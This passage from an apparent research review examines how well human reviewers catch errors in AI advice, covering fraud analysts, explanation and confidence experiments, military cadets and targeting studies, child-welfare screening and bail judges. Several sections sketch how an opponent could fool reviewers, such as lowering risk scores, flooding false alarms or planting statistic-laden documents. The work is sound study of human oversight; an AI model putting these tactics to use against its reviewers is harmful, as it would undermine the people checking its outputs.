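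Two of the new conditions used sham explanations. One listed inputs picked at random, and the other listed irrelevant details such as the seconds in the time of purchase. If these helped as much as real explanations, the benefit couldn't come from an explanation's content.

The researchers also replaced accuracy with an estimate of lost revenue:

share of revenue lost = (3 × value of missed fraud + 0.8 × value of blocked honest purchases) / (4 × value of all honest purchases).

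A missed fraud costs three times its value because the retailer loses the goods, pays fees and may attract more fraud. Blocking an honest customer costs less because she may pay another way. The 4 in the denominator represents the purchase plus future business worth three times as much.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
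| Purchase data | 9.5% | 79 s | 77% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 s | 82% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| The same, with SHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 82% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| The same, with TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 s | 81% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, with LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 83% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| The same, with random inputs | 9.0% | 56 s | 83% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| The same, with irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62 s | 81% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

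The score made the analysts faster and more accurate but didn't significantly reduce lost revenue. None of the explanations improved on the score alone, and taken together, the three real ones slowed the analysts down. The sham explanations did about as well as the real ones.

Accuracy is a poor measure here. Approving every purchase would have been 85% accurate, which is higher than any accuracy in the table, but it would have lost about 13% of revenue if all purchases had the same value. The analysts therefore seem to have been useful despite their lower accuracy.

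Amarasinghe and colleagues counted each escalation as ten minutes, which averages 35 seconds per purchase when analysts escalate 5.9% of purchases and 13 seconds when they escalate 2.2%. If the reported times include those ten minutes, as seems likely, about 22 of the 28 seconds saved by showing the score came from escalating less. That could help a thief who has lowered his score, because escalation is the step at which someone might phone the customer, and an analyst who sees the low score may decide the call is unnecessary.

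Explanations also made the analysts more confident. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, the condition with the largest loss of revenue. They rated the sham explanations as worse information, but this didn't noticeably change their decisions. In interviews, the analysts said that explanations helped them focus on parts of the data. They wanted more context, such as how the highlighted inputs related to past decisions, and a screen that put the relevant facts first.

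Three analysts are a small sample, and they went through the conditions in a fixed order. SHAP came first among the explanations and the sham explanations came last, by which time the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the lower catch rates with explanations could be due to chance. Neither experiment tested the model deciding alone, so they don't show whether the analysts improved on it. However, some of the researchers worked for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, and they had little commercial reason to publish unflattering results.

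The two experiments' results differ partly because of the share of fraud. Analysts who are used to 15% will approve too much if the share is suddenly 50%, and in the first experiment they caught only 36% of the fraud with the data alone and 25% with the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues reasonably treat the artificial 50% share as a flaw. It also roughly resembles an attack in which the share of fraud rises and nobody tells the reviewers. However, the extra fraud was ordinary, so analysts might do even worse against a new kind of fraud.

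### Persuasive explanations

Experiments with members of the public are larger, and they help show why explanations disappoint. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) observed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier studies where explanations had made people more accurate, the AI alone would have been more accurate still. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI's help 75% and the AI alone 87%. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand its reasons.

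To remove the AI's advantage in accuracy, Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people for three tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. In two of the tasks, participants judged whether a beer or book review was positive. In the third, they answered questions from a law school admission test. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave a short argument for an answer to the test question.

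On the beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the AI alone was 84% accurate. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were 89% accurate. With an explanation added, their accuracy was 88%. Explanations made no significant difference on the other tasks either, even when a person had written them.

On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, two opposite effects that the averages hide. The explanations seem to have mainly persuaded people to agree with the AI. In terms of the error condition, they lowered both *o* and *c*, which helps in ordinary use but does harm when the system is under attack.

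Bansal and colleagues then tried to make explanations less one-sided by also showing the case for the second most likely answer when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but they still had to find the right answer, and their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, found a similar problem with explanations from a language model. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4 gave them advice that was right 80% of the time. Adding written explanations made people more likely to be wrong when the advice was wrong. The explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy, and the average time per case rose from 6–7 seconds to 10–12.

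The tutors gained less from the advice than the online workers did, because they overrode correct advice more often. Without advice, the two groups were about equally accurate. Choosing reviewers for their experience may therefore raise *o* as well as *c*, particularly if that experience hasn't made them better at the task.

### Making people think first

If people accept explanations without examining them, a designer can try to make them think before they see the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with photographs of meals. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Otherwise, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate, which was visible in the photograph.

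One group of designs showed the advice and an explanation immediately. The other group used three forms of what the researchers call cognitive forcing. Participants had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it. The table shows how often the 199 people in the analysis found the right ingredient. Its last row is calculated from the other two, so it is approximate.

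| | No advice | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Advice wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Advice right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

On their own, people would have found the ingredient about half the time, but they almost never found it after seeing wrong advice with an explanation. They followed that advice 64% of the time, compared with 48% when they were forced to think (cognitive forcing). Cognitive forcing therefore recovered a little less than half of the accuracy they lost to wrong advice. It had no effect on overall accuracy, apparently because people also rejected more correct advice.

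An opponent could change which design works better by making the advice wrong more often. If people kept behaving as they do in the table, cognitive forcing would be the better design whenever the advice was wrong more than about 21% of the time. Above about 44%, people would do better with no advice than with advice shown immediately. Neither threshold will carry over exactly to payments, but the comparison suggests that cognitive forcing lowers accuracy somewhat while the system works well and raises it when the system fails.

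Participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong, so a bank shouldn't choose between designs by asking its reviewers which they prefer. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, cognitive forcing significantly improved answers when the advice was wrong, but only among people who enjoy effortful thinking.

A 30-second wait on each of the invented bank's 10,890 daily alerts would add 91 hours of reviewer time a day, unless reviewers used the wait to examine the payment. Hiding the score until the reviewer has recorded a first opinion would probably take less time.

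### Confidence as numbers and as words

Showing the AI's confidence can help reviewers see where errors are likely. In each of Bansal and colleagues' two sets of 50 reviews, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident, so its error rate was 28% in that half and 4% in the other. The hypothetical sceptical reviewer would cut the first rate to about 15% but raise the second to 6.4%, so she should check only the less confident half.

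This advantage disappears if the opponent's cases are among those with high confidence. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to confidence that is unrelated to accuracy. Each of 208 online participants saw eight claims, along with a language model's verdict on whether each claim was true and the model's certainty as a percentage. Participants could use the verdict or do more research. The researchers had picked the claims so that the model was wrong half the time, whether its certainty was high or low.

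Participants used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. The certainty ratings influenced them even though the ratings carried no information about which verdicts were right. An opponent who raises a system's confidence in a wrong answer can therefore expect some reviewers to accept that answer, even if they have other evidence.

The experiment also tested whether words work better than numbers. One group saw only the percentage, another also read reasons for the verdict, and a third read an account of what had made the model more or less certain. Use differed by 21 points between high and low certainty in the group that saw only the percentage, and by 12 points in the group that read the account of uncertainty. This gap wasn't significant, but there was no sign that the account made people more sensitive to uncertainty. Some participants found the accounts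 contradictory.

Numbers can be confusing too. For a claim about windmills, the display gave the verdict "False" with 31% certainty. Someone who took that literally would conclude that the claim was probably true, the opposite of the model's verdict. The percentage measured how evenly the model's output was split between "true" and "false", so it wasn't a calibrated probability. A phrase like "I'm not sure, but" is easier to understand, and Warren and colleagues cite work in which people followed a language model's wrong answers less often when it began doubtful answers that way.

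In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, showing people the AI's confidence when it was low worked no better than an explanation alone. Bansal and colleagues did find gains with beer reviews, but they compared giving people both advice and a confidence figure with giving them no advice, so the gains can't be attributed to the confidence figure.

### Evidence on the same screen

Warren and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people check evidence. Each verdict came with two documents that the model had used, which participants could open in the same window. All but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document, and 64% opened both for every claim. In earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, people followed them only 10% to 28% of the time. Making the documents available in the same window probably explains part of the difference, but the earlier tasks were also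 different.

Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The type of explanation made no significant difference to either figure. But 83% of participants without a written explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups, so participants partly substituted explanations for the evidence. That saves time if the explanation is accurate, but a reviewer who reads only a coherent rationale for a wrong verdict may never see the document that contradicts it.

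The experiment can't show how much the evidence itself helped, because every group had access to it. The documents didn't name their sources, so some participants judged credibility by whether a document contained statistics. This suggests that an opponent who can plant documents for the system to read could make them seem more credible to some reviewers by including statistics.

For a fraud reviewer, the equivalent of these documents would be a record of the customer's recent payments and a record of where the payee's money went next. A reviewer can learn more about the payment from either than from a list of weights. Both records are also closer to the context the retailer's analysts asked for.

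### Why the results conflict

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. Attempts to help people do this had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no explicit effect in six. These results are so mixed that a vendor could cite a published experiment in support of almost any design.

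Some of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of the task. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong about book reviews, where most of its mistakes were easy to spot. They made people less accurate when it was wrong about beer reviews or test questions. An explanation can help people notice an obvious mistake, but it can also give them another reason to accept a plausible one, which is the kind opponents will try to cause.

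The time it takes to check a prediction also matters. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) makes a more hopeful claim in its title, which is likely to hold in some settings because an explanation can make checking faster. Suppose a reviewer needs two minutes to check an alert properly, and one alert in 20 is wrong. She spends 40 minutes for each error she could find, so she has good reason to skip the check. If an explanation lets her check in 15 seconds, that falls to five minutes. She can confirm an explanation such as "The delivery address is new" at a glance, but not a numerical distance to the nearest honest payment.

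An attack that raised the error rate to 40% would also reduce the time required to five minutes, even with no explanation. But the reviewer doesn't know that the error rate has changed, so she has no reason to start checking.

Researchers also measure reliance in different ways, and the choice of measure can change the result. Suppose a person would get 50 of 100 yes-or-no cases right without help, but gets only 40 right when she sees wrong advice on all 100. Researchers could report her reliance as 60%, the share of cases in which she agreed with the wrong advice, or as ten percentage points, the drop in her accuracy. If she only ever changed her mind towards the advice, they could also report it as 20%, because she abandoned ten of her 50 right answers.

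Chen and colleagues used the first kind of measure and called it over-reliance. Their participants counted as over-relying in 52% to 54% of cases even when they saw no advice, because the questions were hard. With written reasons, the figure rose to 75% for tutors and 80% for online workers. Only the increase of 23 to 26 points can be an effect of the advice.

A stricter method asks for an answer before and after the advice, and computes two ratios:

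- **Reliance on right advice** is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switches to the advice.
- **Self-reliance** is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person keeps that answer.

Both ratios would be 1 for a perfect reviewer. They leave out cases in which the person already agreed with the system, because nobody can tell reliance from agreement there. Asking for a first answer is also one of Buçinca and colleagues' ways of making people think, so the measurement may reduce the problem it is supposed to measure. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a procedure with several steps, so their participants may have been more careful than a reviewer who sees the system's answer first.

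Twenty of the 22 studies also used novices, so the evidence from the three fraud analysts is more valuable than their number suggests. Experiments with soldiers and officer cadets are worth examining separately for the same reason.

### Errors that an opponent would choose

In most of these experiments, the wrong answers were either a model's ordinary mistakes or mistakes that researchers wrote into a simulated model, and neither kind was designed to get past the reviewer. The fraud-analyst studies are a partial exception. Real thieves made the fraudulent purchases while the retailer's model was in use, so some of them may have adapted to it. They could not have adapted to the explanations, though, because only the experiment used them.

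von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, tested errors that followed a pattern. They asked 46 people to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with advice. One model had learned from equal numbers of each disease. The other had seen far more dengue and diagnosed it too often. The researchers selected cases so that each model's advice was right exactly half the time, which left the pattern of errors as the main difference.

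| | Balanced model | Model biased towards dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on right advice | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Self-reliance | 0.58 | 0.75 |

People rejected more of the biased model's wrong advice, but they also ignored nearly all of its correct advice. The researchers think people noticed the bias and stopped listening, which would be algorithm aversion, or rejecting a system's advice when it is right. Participants had also been told that dengue was very rare in Europe, so they had a good reason to doubt a dengue diagnosis whatever they thought of the model.

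The bias still influenced them. Over the trials, people who used the biased model became more likely to choose dengue even before they saw its advice. Asking reviewers for a first opinion is therefore an imperfect safeguard if they have already picked up the system's bias. An opponent might also exploit the loss of trust by triggering many obvious false alarms in a payment screening system, so that reviewers also dismiss alerts about his real frauds.

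Errors caused by an opponent would probably be harder to notice than a surplus of dengue, because the opponent wants each one to look normal. They would also come after a long period of good advice, which the participants in these experiments had not had. The advice was wrong in 16% to 50% of cases, depending on the experiment, and most sessions were short. People who see an error every few minutes have reason to stay alert, so these experiments may overstate how well reviewers would catch a sudden attack after months at a 5% error rate.

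In Warren and colleagues' experiment, participants rejected 64% of the model's wrong verdicts and 27% of its right ones. If each rejection had reversed the verdict, review would have reduced errors only when the model was wrong more than 29% of the time. Half the verdicts in the experiment were wrong, well above that threshold, but at a 5% error rate review would have introduced far more errors than it corrected. In fact, a rejection only led to more research, which takes time but needn't cause an error. Banks can do something similar by letting a reviewer who doubts a verdict hold the payment until someone has called the customer, instead of making her choose between approving and blocking it. This lowers *o* without requiring her to trust the system more.

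A more direct experiment would pay one group of people to get bad payments approved and another group to stop those payments. The attackers could see some of the explanations and keep adjusting their attempts, as attackers do in tests of models. The reviewers would first work through several weeks of mostly correct advice.

A bank can run a smaller version on its own staff by adding past frauds that had misleadingly low risk scores to the payments they review. If these made up 1% of the invented bank's daily workload, reviewers would see about 109 a day and spend five and a half hours on them in total. The bank would measure *c* directly, and reviewers would regularly see errors they could catch. Because the planted cases would use old tricks, the result would still overestimate how many new kinds of fraud the reviewers would stop.

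## Experiments with soldiers and officer cadets

Soldiers train to make quick decisions that can kill people, so they may treat a system's advice differently from the online volunteers in most experiments on human review. Legal and ethical scholars often assume that soldiers will defer to it. Shereshevsky (2026) objects in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that repetition has brought this assumption close to conventional wisdom, although nobody yet knows whether it is true. The few experiments with military personnel have found less deference than the scholars feared. But some of these experiments made wrong advice unusually easy to resist, and others didn't measure whether participants' decisions were right.

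### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They had a guide to three features: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After practising on five aircraft with no time limit and immediate feedback, they judged ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. The features were partly obscured in the first five of these, and one feature was completely hidden in the last five.

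After most answers, an adviser recommended "friendly" or "enemy", and the participant could keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right. In one of the nine conditions, participants received no advice and their first answer was final.

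Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Advice from a well-tested human changed answers most often, but when the advisers were still in testing, the AI's advice changed answers more often than the human's. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for people with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with a little background know enough about AI to trust it but not enough to see its limits.

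That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data. Very few participants were near the top of the scale, and a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice could be right. A more informative result is that, among people who had done badly in practice, those with more background in AI were better at telling right AI advice from wrong, with accuracy rising from about 50% to nearly 70%.

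Horowitz and Kahn argued that civilians could stand in for soldiers because they saw no reason to expect the two groups to perform this task differently. A later experiment suggests that there is reason to expect a difference.

### The same test at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

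| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer, adviser well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" right AI advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

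The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. The 3.9% is 20 cases out of 516 rounds, but the advice was right in about half of those rounds. Excluding those rounds roughly doubles the rate, to 8.3%. The 8.3% also adjusts for differences between the groups in age, sex, practice results, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

Even 8.3% understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because a cadet who had already misidentified the aircraft would have no reason to change her answer if the advice agreed with it. If participants' first answers were right as often as during practice, wrong advice overturned about 11% of the cadets' right answers and 35% of the civilians'. These estimates are rough because the time limit probably made first answers less accurate.

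The 45% figure is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues call it algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. But cadets got right AI advice in only about 260 of the easier rounds, and they were counted as rejecting it in 229. People who identified 77% of the practice aircraft can't have needed correcting that often. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and kept it. If so, the figure is weak evidence of aversion. The near-equal percentages could also hide a real difference between the groups, because the cadets presumably had fewer mistakes to correct.

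### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training, which includes courses on AI, probably explains the cadets' better results, though they acknowledge they can't prove it. Their statistical model gives little support to the AI part of that explanation. Being a cadet predicted resistance to wrong advice, but background in AI, attitudes to AI and practice results did not.

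Effort is another possible explanation. The civilians got 52% of the practice aircraft right, compared with 50% expected from guessing, even with no time limit and nothing obscured, so many of them may not have been trying very hard. The cadets may have tried harder because the director of a compulsory course asked them to complete the survey and offered a small bonus for doing so. An officer choosing targets presumably tries hard too, so the cadets may be a better guide to soldiers whatever the explanation.

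The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the civilians hardly reacted to the description. (The overall rates of changing answers are about twice as high in the paper's summary table as in its text, for both groups, so the comparison is more dependable than the rates themselves.) Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. That would be right if a system's testing record indicated its accuracy on the case at hand, but in the experiment the advice was wrong about half the time under either description. A testing record can become just as uninformative in war when an enemy finds a new way to fool a well-tested system.

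The cadets also changed their answers about as often in response to a human analyst (6.1%) as to an AI (6.5%), so the apparent automation bias in this experiment may be ordinary willingness to listen to a colleague.

Other limits make the result less general. The participants were students, and fewer than half of the 529 invited completed the survey. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many more people had used AI tools. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about AI. That is fair, but deciding whether to believe an AI might depend on such knowledge.

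The experiment also couldn't test whether people fail to act when a system gives no warning, which is the error an enemy tries to cause by disguising a missile launcher as a lorry. Participants who received no advice had no second chance to answer.

The figures for wrong advice come only from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the guide. The researchers excluded the harder rounds because nobody could tell from the picture whether the advice was right. The figures therefore show only that the cadets resisted wrong advice when the evidence against it was on the screen, and a good decoy removes that evidence.

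### Whose recommendation to strike

For *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a decision-support system that a military uses to choose targets, and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants decided whether to approve strikes, based on information from either the system or human intelligence officers.

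Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human officers, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high. Giving them more detailed information eliminated the gap. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. The paper's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), makes stronger claims. It describes strong evidence of "algorithmic aversion" and attributes "more thoughtful evaluations" of the system's recommendations to explainable AI features.

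These results concern approval, and a greater willingness to strike isn't evidence of better judgement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system recommends 100 strikes, 80 on military targets and 20 on civilians it has mistaken for fighters. Officers with little information approve 50 of the right strikes and 10 of the wrong ones. With more detail, they approve 70 in total. If 66 of those are right and 4 are wrong, the detail has helped them a great deal. If 54 are right and 16 are wrong, it has led them to kill more civilians. Counting approvals would show the same increase, from 60 to 70, in both cases. Explanations made the fraud analysts who reviewed purchases for an online retailer more confident without improving their decisions, which is a reason for caution here.

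The comparison between sources also can't rule out rubber-stamping. An officer who approves 90% of human recommendations and 80% of the system's, without checking any, would count as averse to the algorithm but would still approve most of its mistakes. To find out whether officers follow a system when it is wrong, researchers have to show them wrong recommendations and count how many they approve.

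The gap can also be larger at high civilian risk without officers trusting the system less in those cases. Suppose an officer believes that human analysts are right 90% of the time and the system 85%. If she considers a wrong strike four times as bad as a missed target, she should approve strikes that are at least 80% likely to be right, so she accepts both sources. If civilians nearby make a wrong strike seven times as bad, her threshold rises to 87.5%, and she accepts only the human analysts, even though her trust in the system hasn't changed. Whether her caution is a bias depends on how accurate the two sources really are.

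Approval may also reflect feelings that have little to do with the evidence. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security says the paper links vengefulness towards the adversary to higher approval. If this second-hand account is right, it is another reason not to treat approval as a measure of judgement.

### Labels on a gunner's screen

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an Australian experiment that counted right and wrong decisions. In it, 81 trainee officers played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached or walked past the soldiers. The trainees could shoot by clicking on the stranger, but their orders allowed this only after "positive identification of hostile intent".

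In one series of clips, the stranger carried a rifle or a camera and wore military or civilian clothes. In the other, a man or a woman carried a gun or a phone. Some clips had labels like those that object-recognition software adds to video, and the labels were sometimes incorrect. The study could compare decisions made with correct labels, incorrect labels and no labels in otherwise identical scenes.

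The labels made no statistically significant difference. Dobos and colleagues note that both optimists and pessimists about military AI assume that soldiers will pay attention to it, but these trainees apparently relied on what they could see for themselves. One possible explanation is that the instructions warned them that labels could be wrong. Ignoring the labels was also sensible if the trainees noticed how unreliable the labels were.

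The object the stranger carried affected trainees' accuracy much more in the first series. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logit model, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, they imply that in the clearer footage trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only 29% when he had a camera. By this calculation, they shot most of the strangers with cameras, the error that a correct label should help to prevent. In the second series, the same calculation gives about 95% correct decisions whether the stranger had a gun or a phone, so a label could have improved them only slightly.

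A study of this size could also have missed a moderate effect. In the first series, the estimates of the labels' effects are uncertain enough that the labels could have changed the share of right decisions by around ten percentage points, which would matter a great deal to the person holding the camera. The result is good evidence that trainees didn't follow the labels blindly, but it doesn't show that labels have no effect.

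The difference between this task and the Israeli one probably matters more than the difference between the two armies. The Australian trainees could see the stranger for themselves, as the cadets could see an aircraft's wings. An officer who receives a recommendation based on intercepted calls and a database of suspects may have nothing comparable to look at. She could then reject a wrong recommendation only if she had other intelligence or distrusted the system in general, and general distrust would also lead her to reject correct recommendations.

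### What senior officers say they trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment from October 2023 with officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The officers were shown hypothetical systems whose attributes varied at random, which let Lushenko estimate how much each attribute affected their trust. Their trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations.

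Lushenko (2024) also ran a survey experiment on battlefield AI, described in the Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify*. He varied nine attributes of military technologies, including how forces would use them and under what oversight. He found that service members doubted the merits of working with AI in a hypothetical war against an adversary of similar strength. Their trust depended on a machine's technical specifications, its perceived effectiveness and the regulation around it.

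These answers can help an army predict which systems its officers will accept, but they don't show how well officers would detect errors. Stated attitudes can also be a poor guide to behaviour. The West Point cadets were more likely to disagree than to agree that AI is more accurate than people, while the civilians clearly tended to agree. Yet the cadets followed AI advice about as readily as human advice.

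### Fatigue, tempo and command pressure

The typical West Point cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes, and the Australian trainees watched about four minutes of video in total. Neither is long enough to show how people behave in the tenth hour of a shift, or after three months with a system that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of automation research which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. In their own experiment, the advice was wrong about half the time, so the cadets had more reason to stay alert than soldiers who use a good system every day.

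Time pressure was also mild, and its effect alone is unknown. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Greater time pressure may have made them rely more on advice, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, which made it more reasonable to take advice, and they always came last.

A real targeting system can change the tempo much more. In an illustration by Shereshevsky, people working without AI identify 100 lawful targets in a year, and a system generates 50 a day. One officer reviewing those 50 in an eight-hour day would have less than ten minutes for each, even without breaks. Press reports describe very fast approvals in Gaza and AI speeding up strikes on Iran, and none of these experiments reproduced that pace.

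Tempo can also determine which choices an officer sees. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a situation in which an AI highlights a single building when aircraft have only minutes of fuel left. The system has already narrowed the options before the commander weighs them. An officer could examine the recommended building carefully and still never learn of a better target or a reason to wait. Experiments that present one recommendation at a time can't detect this problem.

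No one in these studies had a superior demanding more targets, or comrades who would die if they hesitated. Participants could refuse a strike without consequences for themselves. They knew that researchers were recording their choices, which may have made them more careful. Kahn and colleagues add that an army could adopt procedures that call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants. Those procedures would cause errors even if the soldiers were sceptical, and a survey of individuals would not detect them.

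Most of these pressures seem likely to make officers approve more and check less, but stress can also lead people to reject a system's correct output. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

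Kahn and colleagues suggest testing such effects with teams in a laboratory. An army could also test them in a field exercise, where the organisers know what every target really is. One team would place decoys and disguise its vehicles, while another reviewed a system's recommendations over several long shifts, under a commander who wanted results quickly. The organisers could then count the decoys reviewers approved, the real targets they refused and the disguised vehicles nobody noticed.

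## Records of systems in use

Records of predictive systems in use cover people who made real decisions, sometimes for years, whereas participants in an experiment know that researchers are watching and that nobody will get hurt. But nobody arranged the recorded cases to allow a fair comparison, so researchers depend on historical accidents that provide one.

### Call screeners with the wrong scores

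Allegheny County in Pennsylvania runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and its call workers decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from administrative records. If the model rated a child as very likely to be removed from home, the screen also showed a "mandatory" label. A worker could then decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

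Some of the scores were wrong because faulty database queries returned zeros for facts such as a family's past contact with the welfare system. The county disclosed the fault, which gave De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova a natural experiment (an unplanned comparison) for *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). They recalculated the scores and checked whether workers had followed the wrong ones. Their data cover 11,802 reports on which workers had a choice.

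| What the worker saw | Which cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label | All | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label | Those that should not have had it | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Correct score was higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | All others | About 30% |

Workers investigated underrated families about twice as often as other families with the same displayed score, so they were not simply obeying the screen. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since social workers who visited offered services to more than half of the underrated families investigated in that range, compared with 15% of the others.

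The workers did take the tool into account. Before the county introduced the tool, they investigated 58% of the cases that deserved a "mandatory" label. Afterwards they investigated 71% of such cases, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%.

Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They rejected 43% of the mistaken "mandatory" labels, only slightly more than the 34% of all "mandatory" labels they rejected. Some of these rejections were probably sensible, since a worker may know that a colleague visited the family last week.

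De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well partly because they could hear the allegation and open the original records, which were correct even when the model's inputs weren't. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. The screen showed no reasons for the score. Showing the inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but workers might also have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records. The second possibility is serious because, in the experiment by Warren and colleagues, people who received a written explanation opened fewer of the underlying documents.

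The study compares the workers with what the tool would have shown without the fault, so it can't show whether they improve on a tool that works properly.

### Bail judges who overrode a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses records of 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. For each defendant, the judge received a report with a recommendation to release or detain and two scores, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. Between 2016 and 2020, judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and more than half of the recommendations to detain.

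A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one because she releases more people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 of them miss court or get arrested. At the same rate, the algorithm would release the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores. If 14 of those would have missed court or been arrested, the judge's overrides added two cases of misconduct.

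Like Kleinberg and colleagues, the researchers compared strict and lenient judges to deal with the missing outcomes of jailed defendants. They used the trend from strict to lenient judges to estimate what would have happened if everyone below a given score had gone free. Without this estimate, using only best-case and worst-case guesses about the jailed defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. Several ways of estimating the trend gave similar answers, which is some reassurance.

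On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The good judges differed from the others in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. Both groups used the recorded inputs in much the same way. In a survey, the good judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After a different defendant was arrested for serious violence while on release, they jailed more people whom the algorithm rated as low-risk.

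The good judges would have been hard to pick out in advance. They had about as much experience as the rest and differed notably only in that fewer had worked in law enforcement. A bank deciding which of its fraud reviewers should be free to override the screen probably has to record each reviewer's overrides and check how they turned out.

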